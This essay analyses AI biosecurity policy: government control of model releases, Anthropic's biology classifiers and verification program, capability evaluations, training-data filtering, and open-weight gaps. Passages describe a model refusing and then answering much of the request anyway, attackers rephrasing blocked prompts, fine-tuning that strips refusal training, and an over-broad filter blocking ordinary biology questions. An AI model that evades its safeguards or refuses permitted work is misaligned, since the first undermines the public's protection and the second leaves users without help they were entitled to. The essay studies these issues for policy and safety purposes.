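Commentators began to call this a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the executive order had created one in practice, and Lee (2026) agreed in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The left-leaning Center for American Progress made the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It accepted that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model, but warned that this president could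 use secret approvals to favor allies and punish critics. Because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, many people already suspected that the June order was partly retaliation.

The claim is mostly right, although no law requires a developer to wait for permission. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process. After seeing a competitor lose two products on a Friday evening, a developer is unlikely to treat the next request as optional. Just Security predicted that courts would quickly stop any compulsory system without a basis in statute, but courts can do so only if someone sues, and companies that cooperate will not bring a case.

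The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still could not tell which models it covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information. VandeHei's report of rejected models indicates that officials were nevertheless controlling releases by December.

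A software company in 1992 could at least find out that the limit was 40 bits and design its product to meet it. Without a published standard, an AI developer cannot know in advance which abilities will delay a release, and outsiders cannot judge whether officials treat its competitors the same way. Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could publish technical criteria through an existing category of temporary export controls. That would give developers a known limit, but officials would have to revise it as open-weight models improved.

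## Biological restrictions on closed models

The Commerce Department's June order on Fable 5 was about hacking and lasted 18 days. Anthropic's own limits on the model's use in biology have been in force since its release. At first the company blocked almost every biology request. It now lets most everyday questions through, but professional biologists still need its approval to use its best models for their research. Whether this restriction is worth the burden on biologists depends partly on how much an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers have tried to measure this with written tests and laboratory experiments, and the two methods have given very different results.

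### Written tests against experts

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. It focuses on methods that someone could misuse but leaves out openly hazardous material. Götting and colleagues (2025), who introduced the test, gave virologists questions matched to their specialties and let them use the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8 percent and outperformed 94 percent of them.

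A year later, no expert who had taken the test could match the leading models. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit that helped develop the test, evaluated two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The later version scored 52.0 percent, becoming the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to beat every expert. GPT-5.5 also beat every expert on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and of work with especially worrying human pathogens. On a fourth test, of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, one person scored higher than GPT-5.5 but had answered only two questions.

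These scores measure the model's knowledge and may overstate what a customer could get from it, because OpenAI had switched off its separate biology filters for the assessment. Only the model's own training could still make it refuse. It answered every question on the virology test but refused many requests in a set of protein-design tasks.

Three SecureBio biologists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions. The models usually gave only general advice on dangerous subjects. The biologists thought this would limit how much the models helped a novice, but that the advice might still guide an experienced scientist. When asked to plan research on a set of samples, the later version proposed much the same experiments as a real study that was still unpublished.

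The model sometimes declined a task, suggested a safer alternative and then worked on that alternative in a way that answered much of the original request. This is a good reason to have a separate classifier check the answers as well as the questions. SecureBio did not systematically test how easily a determined user could get around the safeguards.

Anthropic also tested Mythos 5, the model underneath Fable 5, using unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. The task was to predict how genetic changes to a simple virus that doctors use to deliver treatments would affect the assembly of its outer shell. Anthropic had not trained its models for this, yet they did better than sophisticated biological models built to work with proteins. Anthropic described shell assembly as the simplest trait to predict in this setting, and predicting it is a long way from designing a dangerous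 virus. But the result suggests that a language model can now do some of the work that used to require a specialized biological model.

### Novices in real laboratories

Laboratory experiments have given much weaker results. In the largest, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little relevant experience into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the laboratory work of producing a virus.

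Only 5.2 percent of those with AI and 6.6 percent of those without it completed the core tasks, which is four or five people in each group. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, though even that might have been chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

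In a smaller trial, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) asked ten novices to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Those with AI did somewhat better, but with only ten people the difference could easily have been luck.

Novices gained far more from AI when the work was on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology questions and problems and found that those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. The novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets that experts also took. But they generally did worse than the models alone.

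That last result helps explain why a model can beat virologists on a written test and barely help a novice in a laboratory. A test question already states the problem and includes the relevant facts. A novice may not notice that an experiment has failed until days later, or may leave out the detail needed to explain the failure. The novice also may not realize when the model is wrong. Even perfect advice does not give anyone steady hands or the ability to recognize healthy cells.

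A long series of tasks makes the difference harder to see. Suppose a hypothetical novice has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at each of five independent tasks, and AI raises this to 60 percent. The chance of completing all five more than doubles, from about 3 percent to about 8 percent. But in two groups of 75 people, about two would finish without AI and six with it, a difference that a trial of this size would often miss. An improvement that looks modest on one task could therefore matter a good deal if many people attempted the whole series.

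Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organization RAND, dispute the idea that hands-on skill is a reliable barrier. Experts often call this skill tacit knowledge, because people learn it by practice and cannot easily write it down. Brent and McKelvey argue that much of what makes technical projects succeed can be put into words, so a language model can supply it. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 and judged that these could already guide a motivated person through dangerous biological work.

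Their argument weakens the claim that some skills can never be learned from text. They assessed the models' advice in conversation rather than watching people try to use it, as Hong and colleagues did, so the argument does not show how often a person would succeed with the text. One extremist's success is also little evidence of how many others would fail. But people planning an attack may be more persistent than trial volunteers, and they can keep trying for years.

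The laboratory trials also left out the people who might gain most. A biologist with a doctorate can already do the routine work, ask precise questions and recognize a bad answer. Anthropic gave such biologists a written planning exercise before it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Those with AI models scored 64 percent, compared with 37 percent for those with only the internet, though graders did not consider even the best plan fully workable. The case for restricting the strongest models therefore depends less on the risk from novices than on the risk from people who have some skill but lack some expertise. It also depends on a judgment about models newer than those in the laboratory trials.

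### Fable 5 at its release

Anthropic used to restrict much less. In 2025, when it introduced stricter safeguards for an earlier model, it aimed to stop only "the most pernicious" misuses, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. With Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer sure blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough. Models had become better at real scientific work, and the company worried about well-funded groups that would use them for risky research.

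Anthropic therefore set Fable 5's safety classifier to catch most requests about biology and chemistry. When the classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user saw a notice, which Anthropic calls a fallback. According to the models' system card, a technical report on testing and safety, Fable 5 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 wherever the classifiers were triggered. Someone asking about biology was therefore usually paying the new model's price, or close to it, for the older model's answers.

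The filter caught many ordinary questions. AIChief, drawing on The Verge's reporting, wrote that Fable 5 would not answer requests about hay fever, asthma medicine and antibiotic resistance. The model did explain what cancer and DNA are. Opus 4.8 usually gave accurate answers to the questions Fable 5 did not answer, so most of these users lost very little.

Anthropic said that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback, but that figure covered every kind of user and every restricted subject, including hacking. Most sessions probably had nothing to do with biology, so biologists could still have found the model almost useless for their work even though fallbacks were rare overall.

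The company knew the filter was too broad. It later explained that developing a more precise one first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Other users got Fable 5 sooner as a result, but most of the burden fell on people with biology questions. That was defensible for a few weeks, particularly since those people could still use Opus, but it would have been much harder to defend as a permanent arrangement.

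### The August update

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms or help with a biology course, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

Anthropic trains this kind of classifier on examples that it prepares according to written rules it calls a constitution. The company rewrote those rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, made new training examples and retrained the classifier.

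The rules sort requests roughly by danger. The classifier is supposed to block clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests and, as with hacking, a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless. At release, this margin covered most of biology. The August update narrowed the margin but left dual-use requests blocked, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

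Drawing the line further out is difficult. Anthropic pointed out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A classifier often cannot determine from a single request whether the person wants to develop a treatment or cause harm.

The 85 percent figure is only partly informative. The August announcement applied it to biology-related fallbacks in general, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on September 1, applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Either description could be true even if a virologist saw no improvement. Anthropic also did not give the number of biology fallbacks before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how many people still run into the filter.

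The August announcement also omitted the most important safety figure, which is how many harmful requests the classifier misses. Anthropic wrote only that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use content. A developer can reduce false alarms without missing more dangerous requests by making a classifier better at telling requests apart. Making the same classifier less strict also reduces false alarms, but it will probably miss more dangerous requests. Anthropic said its classifier had become more discerning, which is plausible given the retraining, but miss rates from before and after would have shown whether it had.

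The most detailed evidence in the launch announcement concerned safeguards against hacking. People invited to break them spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal method, although Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one. Success against hacking requests does not show that a different classifier works as well on biology. Anthropic might reasonably worry that detailed results would help attackers find weak spots. But a single overall rate would help them very little, and independent testers could check the rest in confidence.

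By August, the fallback had also changed, and Fable 5 was passing blocked requests to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8. This was good for users, but sending a request to a weaker model protects the public only if that model is less able to help an attacker. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model, released in November, scored 85.1 percent on protein design. Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 percent with its safeguards off, higher than the 79.1 percent of September's Mythos 5.1. Designing useful proteins is not the same as designing a weapon, and ordinary customers get Opus with safeguards on. But because the models are so close in ability, safety depends increasingly on Opus's own filters.

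### Why most blocked requests are innocent

Even with an accurate classifier, most blocked requests will be harmless, because so few people are trying to make biological weapons. In a hypothetical week, a model receives 10 million biology requests, 10 of which are dangerous. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest will block 9 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

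| Invented case | Dangerous requests blocked | Innocent requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 9 of 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 85 percent fewer false alarms | 9 of 10 | 15,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Starting case with 1,000 times as many dangerous requests | 9,000 of 10,000 | 99,900 | 1 in 12 |

Cutting false alarms by 85 percent makes the model much more pleasant to use, but one dangerous request in ten still gets through. Even if dangerous requests were a thousand times as common, eleven out of twelve blocked requests would be harmless.

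A developer cannot treat a blocked request as evidence of bad intent. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself mean the user has broken the rules. Reporting every blocked user to the police would produce thousands of false accusations for each real suspect.

The 90 percent catch rate in the example is also less protective than it sounds, because an attacker can rephrase a blocked question and try again. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. A classifier that blocks a question will probably block other wordings of it too, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

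A developer can, however, look for patterns in repeated attempts. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all requests to Fable 5 and similar models, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. One blocked question about a virus means almost nothing, but fifty in a week from an account with no connection to biology might deserve a closer look. A working virologist would produce the same pattern, so a developer that doesn't know who the user is has to either block the virologist or trust the attacker.

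Whether 100,000 false alarms a week are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. If a user loses a dollar's worth of time because a slightly weaker model answers, the total is $5.2 million a year. The filter would then be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of a pandemic that does a trillion dollars of damage by as little as 1 in 190,000. The result is different for blocked researchers, because delaying a promising drug can cause deaths as well as financial losses. The strongest case is therefore for a broad filter on the general public with a quick way for researchers to get past it.

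### Trusted access for biologists

Anthropic planned such a route from the beginning. It announced the Life Sciences Verification Program on September 1, together with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the two, like their predecessors, as one model with two levels of safeguards. Approved biologists can use Mythos 5.1 for professional research and development in the life sciences, but the other restrictions, such as those on hacking, still apply.

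Anthropic developed the program with the US government and said they had enrolled the first participants together. Only certain American organizations had access then. The company wanted to add others, in the US and abroad, "as quickly as possible," but was coordinating this with the government. By November, life scientists could apply to use the newer Mythos 5.2, which was available to vetted organizations.

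The September announcement did not give the criteria for admission, the time a decision takes or the process for appealing a rejection. It also left unclear whether the government can veto an applicant or only give advice. The Ninth Circuit panel objected to similar gaps in the encryption licensing rules. A private company does not have to meet the same standards, but the case for applying those standards is much stronger if officials are in practice choosing who may use the model.

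Approved users also have to accept some monitoring. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos 5.2 prompts and answers for 30 days. The company promised in June not to train new models on this data, to log every time an employee views it, and to delete it on time in almost all cases. Many drug companies will still hesitate, because their unpublished molecules are among their most valuable secrets.

Anthropic has been developing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to deal with this. The customer keeps the records in its own cloud storage, automated software checks them there, and the customer's own staff do any human review unless the parties agree otherwise. This protects trade secrets better, but it relies on the customer to investigate its own employees. While the system was in development, Anthropic let eligible cybersecurity customers keep existing agreements under which it stored nothing,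 but it did not mention the same exception for biologists.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach with GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research that it introduced in April 2026 and offered first to approved business customers in the United States. Here too, the company has to judge whether an organization does legitimate research and can control what its staff do with the model.

Large American institutions are the easiest to approve because they have safety committees, lawyers, a public record of research and someone to hold responsible. A two-person start-up, a retired professor or a community laboratory where amateurs share equipment may have none of these. Verifying such applicants takes at least as much work as verifying a large company and brings in much less revenue. A developer with limited staff will probably leave them until last, even if it doesn't want to exclude them.

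Anthropic's other help for scientists only partly fills the gap. In *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to researchers worldwide. Applicants need a principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a laboratory, at an academic or nonprofit institution. Biologists and chemists on the plan can use only Opus models. A university laboratory in Kenya could get Claude for free, but not the version that an approved American company uses for drug design. An independent researcher would get neither the subscription nor that version.

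Foreign laboratories also have to wait for a decision that involves another country's government. The wait might be justified for a few weeks while officials test the program. If it continues, it will exclude many scientists who study outbreaks where they begin, the same group that most needed the withheld details of the bird-flu papers in 2012.

People at respected institutions can also have bad intentions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. Anthropic has said that it blocked researchers who were using Claude for possible bioweapon research (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*). Vetting an organization makes an attack by an outsider less likely but does little to stop an insider, so monitoring has to continue after approval.

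A government weapons program would be even harder to keep out. Anthropic cited a US intelligence assessment that several countries probably have active biological or chemical weapons programs. Such a country could set up a plausible research company, recruit someone at a real one or use a different model. Trusted access is more likely to stop people with some skill but little organizational support. The trial of biologists with doctorates suggests that such people might gain a lot from AI.

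### What researchers lost

It is difficult to say how much research the biology filter prevented. Most published complaints are about absurd examples. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* repeated a joke that Fable 5 would not explain how babies are made, but also reported that harmless requests had stopped some sessions mid-task. Interrupting a task is worse than refusing a question, because people use these models for work that runs for hours. A single file that mentions a virus might cause a data analysis to be switched to a weaker model or stopped altogether.

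These accounts show that the filter was a nuisance, but they do not identify any experiments that a laboratory abandoned or drugs that were delayed. Biologists who could not use Fable 5 still had Opus and competitors' products. Some may never have tried Fable 5 because they had heard that it did not do biology, so they had no blocked requests to report.

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times as fast for its protein specialists and produced strong candidates for 9 of 14 protein targets. In tests by two outside organizations on 12 targets, nearly half of the proteins designed by Mythos 5.1 bound to their targets, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic said is typical. At these rates, a laboratory would have to make and test about 20 of the model's designs to find ten that bind, instead of the usual 67 to 100.

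Those figures come from a company with a product to sell, and it chose the targets. They also overstate how much the filter limited biologists, since the right comparison is with the model that a blocked biologist could use. The protein-design scores suggest that the difference between Mythos and an unrestricted Opus had become small by November. But Fable 5 passes molecular design requests to Opus, which has its own safeguards, so an unapproved biologist may not get Opus's full ability. A fair estimate would require giving approved and unapproved laboratories the same projects and comparing their progress. Anthropic could arrange this while it has more applicants than places.

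### Comparison with export-grade encryption

Anthropic reserves Fable 5's full biological abilities for approved scientists, much as the foreign version of Netscape's browser in 1997 used its 128-bit encryption only with approved banks. Both companies sold the general public a deliberately weaker product. They first gave full access to large, well-known American institutions or to customers those institutions could vouch for.

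The 40-bit limit made browser users less safe from criminals every time they sent a password, and most probably didn't know it. When Fable 5's filter sends a question to Opus, the user gets a slightly worse answer and a notice explaining why. The 40-bit limit also applied to every message, while the filter doesn't affect most users.

The more important difference is that the company can correct a mistake quickly. The effects of the 40-bit limit lasted beyond 2015, whereas Anthropic replaced its biology classifier for every user within two months of releasing Fable 5. It can tighten the classifier just as quickly if it discovers that dangerous requests are getting through.

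Anthropic can loosen Fable 5's filter on its own, unlike Netscape, which wanted to remove the 40-bit limit but needed the government's permission. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to loosen the filter, because biologists are paying customers. But after the June order, it may be reluctant to relax a biology safeguard without asking officials first. Officials are already involved in the verification program, and each foreign laboratory that joins will need some form of agreement between the company and the government.

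Competition may also affect how long a strict filter can last, as it did with the encryption controls. A foreign laboratory that cannot join Anthropic's program can already choose another model. If that model is also closed, its developer may have similar safeguards, and the two companies could agree on common rules for verifying biologists. If the laboratory instead downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, no company will check its requests.

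## Biological capabilities in models anyone can download

A safety classifier like the one on Fable 5 is a separate program on the developer's servers, so anyone who downloads a model can run it on their own computer without the classifier. The developer also can't ban these users by closing their accounts, because they don't need accounts to run the model. Any protection for an open-weight model must therefore be in the weights before release.

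Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and this training stays with the weights, but it is easy to undo. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred or fewer steps of further training consistently defeated existing methods of making refusal training permanent. Ordinary customization by well-meaning users can also weaken it.

Open-weight models also refuse less to begin with. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models with 542 prompts, all written by biologists with doctorates. A model should refuse 398 of the prompts when they come from the general public and answer the other 144. The most cautious closed models refused almost all the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless ones.

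Some closed models' scores changed during the three months SecureBio was finishing the test. Google added refusals on its servers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro began to refuse almost 30 percent more of the dangerous prompts without refusing more harmless ones. Google could not have done this for copies that people had already downloaded.

SecureBio argues that even the best safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if people can download a capable model that refuses very little. That is true of anything the downloadable model can already do. The safeguards still limit access to whatever the closed model does better, until an open-weight model matches it.

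### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Data exclusion is meant to stop a model from acquiring a dangerous ability. The best-known example in biology is Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, released with its weights in February 2025. Evo 2 trained on about 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA, from all domains of life. It learned to predict the next letter in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Because natural selection has shaped those sequences, the model can also estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful.

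The developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. Later in 2025, researchers used Evo models to design complete genomes for bacterial viruses, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. The ability to design human viruses in the same way would be much more dangerous.

*The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at modeling the sequences of human viruses and at predicting their properties. This also hurts medicine, since the model is less useful to a laboratory that wants to know whether a new flu mutation matters.

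Genetic sequences are relatively easy to filter, because databases label them by organism and a developer can remove a whole category at once. It is less clear how much this achieves. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* notes that all organisms share ancestors, so a model may learn things from one group that also apply to another. If enough of this knowledge carries over to dangerous viruses, leaving out their sequences will achieve little, though Evo 2's weaker results suggest that not all of it does. The research organization Epoch AI also warns that later training can partly restore what a developer left out.

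### Filtering a language model's training data

Filtering is harder for a language model, because the relevant knowledge is scattered through millions of ordinary documents. To see whether filtering could be done, O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several small language models of the same size from scratch. The models differed mainly in what the researchers had removed from their training data.

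The filter had two stages. First, the researchers had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents about potentially dangerous biology, and a simple program searched all the training data for those terms. About 92 percent of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept. In the second stage, a small classifier could check the rest and restore those that were ordinary biology.

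The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4 percent of the main training data and 9.4 percent of the data for a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier only in the final stage, where it removed 5.0 percent of the documents. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 percent right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a second format in which the model could not compare the answers, and the filtered models did about as well as chance in that format.

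The filtered models did not measurably lose any unrelated ability. The researchers tested them on 53 school and professional subjects outside biology, as well as reading comprehension and common sense. They also tested high-school and college biology, and described the effects on general ability as minor.

These tests would not measure how much less useful the model had become to a virologist. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, so the discarded documents must have included a good deal of legitimate science. A closed model can refuse a question from the public and still answer it for an approved scientist, but nobody can get the answer from a downloaded model that never learned it.

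O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way around this for closed models. A developer could filter the training data, then give only trusted users a version connected to a library of dual-use papers. This would work because a filtered model can still use information that someone supplies. For the same reason, filtering gives open-weight models only limited protection, although a person who has already found the right paper needs the model less.

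The filtered models were also much harder to tamper with. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of training designed to teach them the missing material, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added afterwards. Combining the two kinds of safeguard worked better than either alone, but none of the models withstood every combination of attacks.

The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, expecting that a misinformed model would be safer than an ignorant one, but they found no clear benefit. The false documents often raised the models' scores on the weapons-related test, possibly by making the models more familiar with biological language.

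It is uncertain how well these results apply to the strongest open-weight models. The experimental models had 6.9 billion weights, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the data that remained. The test also measured recall, but someone trying to misuse a model might care more about its ability to plan work or find out why an experiment failed. Still, for factual knowledge, these results are the best public evidence that a safeguard can last after release. Several large developers said in 2025 that they also filtered their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained exactly what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

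### How common safeguards are

Few developers of biological models take such precautions. In earlier work, Epoch AI found that only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards, a widely quoted figure. Epoch has since surveyed 1,196 models released after September 2024 and found almost the same share, 3.2 percent. Only 2.5 percent had a documented pre-release risk assessment, and 2.3 percent had a reported test for dangerous capabilities.

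Even these figures overstate how often biologists safeguard their models, because the survey included leading language models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Of those leading models, 95 percent had safeguards, compared with 1.4 percent of the others, or roughly 17 biological models. About six of those 17 were trained on filtered data.

Most of the models without safeguards are probably not dangerous. Nearly half of the models in the survey design proteins or small molecules, the basic work of drug discovery, and many do only one narrow task. Epoch counted only safeguards that developers had documented, and did not judge whether they worked. The low figure for risk assessments is more worrying, because a developer that hasn't assessed its model cannot know whether the model needs safeguards.

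The survey also helps explain why the approach to closed language models would be hard to apply to biological models. Universities build most of these biological models, and few have staff who could run a verification program or watch for misuse around the clock. Only 3.8 percent of the models were available solely through a developer's servers. About 23 percent had public weights, and 46 percent had public training data, which another group could use to build a similar model.

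Money is less of a barrier to building biological models than to building language models. The largest biological models took about a hundredth of the computing that the leading language models took, and Epoch thinks progress depends more on good data. A rule based on computing, like the Commerce Department's January 2025 rule, would therefore miss almost all biological models.

### Testing before release

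A developer that plans to publish a model's weights needs to know what other people could turn the model into, as well as what it does at release. OpenAI tried to measure this in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. Its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The copy did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. In biology, the copy was perhaps slightly better than existing open-weight models, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

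This was the right kind of test, but the two comparisons are not equally reassuring. If every developer releases a model only slightly more capable than the last open-weight one, each release looks acceptable while the total increase becomes large. A fixed threshold avoids this problem if it is set in the right place. o3 was below OpenAI's threshold, yet it had outscored 94 percent of the virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test.

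*The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that governments should focus on the period before release, when a test can still change the outcome. It recommends that evaluators consider what a model could do with additional biological data, which others may have even if the developer does not.

Governments can also test foreign models, though they have much less influence over what happens next. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, but only for hacking capabilities. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

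In one test, K3 had to develop working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier. But K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

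In the other test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so the models would probably do worse against a well-run company. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

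Moonshot took more care with its next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the model in October. This may do little to limit hacking, which depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, and Moonshot had strong reasons to keep improving that skill.

Biology might be easier to filter than hacking, because more of the relevant knowledge consists of specific facts and laboratory methods that a model cannot deduce from general skill. The results of O'Brien and colleagues are consistent with this, but a filter might not work as well on a model the size of K3.1 Pro.

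K3's hacking scores don't show how much it could help someone misuse biology. A model can be strong in one subject and mediocre in the other, and the two institutes did not test K3 on laboratory problems or protein design. This gap matters because officials need to know what downloadable models can already do in biology before they decide how strictly to limit a closed one.

### How far behind open-weight models are

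Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary with the test. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the gap in hacking was four to seven months.

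The gap may be longer than the averages suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably closer to the gap a user would notice.

Suppose an American company finishes a closed model on January 1 that could greatly help a trained biologist make a weapon, and the company and the government completely prevent the public from using this ability. If open-weight models are four months behind, anyone can download a model with the same ability around May 1, so the restriction delays public access by four months. If officials act only after the closed model has been public for two months, the restriction blocks access for only the remaining two.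 The table compares the four-month gap with longer gaps and with a hypothetical 18-month project to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

| Measure of the gap | Gap in months | Months gained if the restriction starts two months late | Share of an 18-month project that fits into the full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 | 2 | 22 percent |
| Hacking, July 2026 (AI Security Institute) | 4–7 | 2–5 | 22–39 percent |
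| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 | 6–8 | 44–56 percent |

Restricting each new model delays public access to its new abilities by four months, and the delay stays at four months however many models are restricted. By comparison, the export controls on encryption kept strong encryption out of most foreign customers' browsers for almost five years.

A project can gain more time by starting before the dangerous model exists. If researchers had begun the 18-month vaccine project a year before January 1, a four-month restriction would cover most of the remaining six months, and a seven-month restriction would cover all of them.

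The restriction might also change the gap. If developers of open-weight models learn partly by distilling closed ones, cutting off their access could slow them down. But customers who lose access to a closed model might help fund its competitors instead. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 helped Chinese developers in this way, though the order lasted only 18 days.

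All these figures describe general ability or hacking. The gap in biology could be shorter or longer, and for specialized biological models there may be no gap, because scientists often publish the best ones. Someone who downloads a model still has to do the laboratory work, and the trials with novices found that AI helped little with it.

### Proposals for controlling open weights

American export law does little about any of this because of the exclusion for published material, which the Commerce Department kept in its January 2025 rule on model weights. Six months earlier, another part of the department had advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended watching them for signs of danger. A practical reason for leaving open weights out, according to Tech Policy Press, is that nobody can contain a model's distribution once its weights are public.

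That is a good argument against trying to recall a published model, but it does not apply to a model that is still on its developer's servers. Another article in Tech Policy Press argues that the government's safety reviews should cover open-weight models, and that officials should be able to block a model that fails. It rejects the objection that safeguards are pointless because people can remove them, noting that determined people can also defeat the safeguards on closed models. But the two cases differ in degree, because the developer of a closed model can respond to an attack, while one person can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model once for everyone else.

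The stronger objection, which the article quotes from the journalist Tony Peng, is that an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If an American company withheld a model and Moonshot published an equally capable one the next month, the ban would achieve very little. It would achieve more if the American model were well ahead of foreign models, or had a dangerous ability in biology that they lacked. Officials would have to test the foreign models to find out.

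Other proposals would match the form of release to the danger. Just Security published an argument that export controls on open models would be porous, and that policymakers should instead decide how each model may be released based on its risks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues for tiers of openness based on rigorous assessments. A developer might publish a harmless model in full, give vetted laboratories the weights of a riskier one, and keep the most dangerous models on its own servers. This approach makes sense for biology, where risk varies widely between models. The middle tier is the weakest because a vetted user can leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA.

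Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. One candidate is computing hardware, because developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a leading language model. The United States already restricts China's access to these chips. Governments can also regulate the cloud companies that rent chips to many of the people who run the largest models. Neither chokepoint helps much with most biological models, because a university can train one with modest equipment and a user can run it on a single computer.

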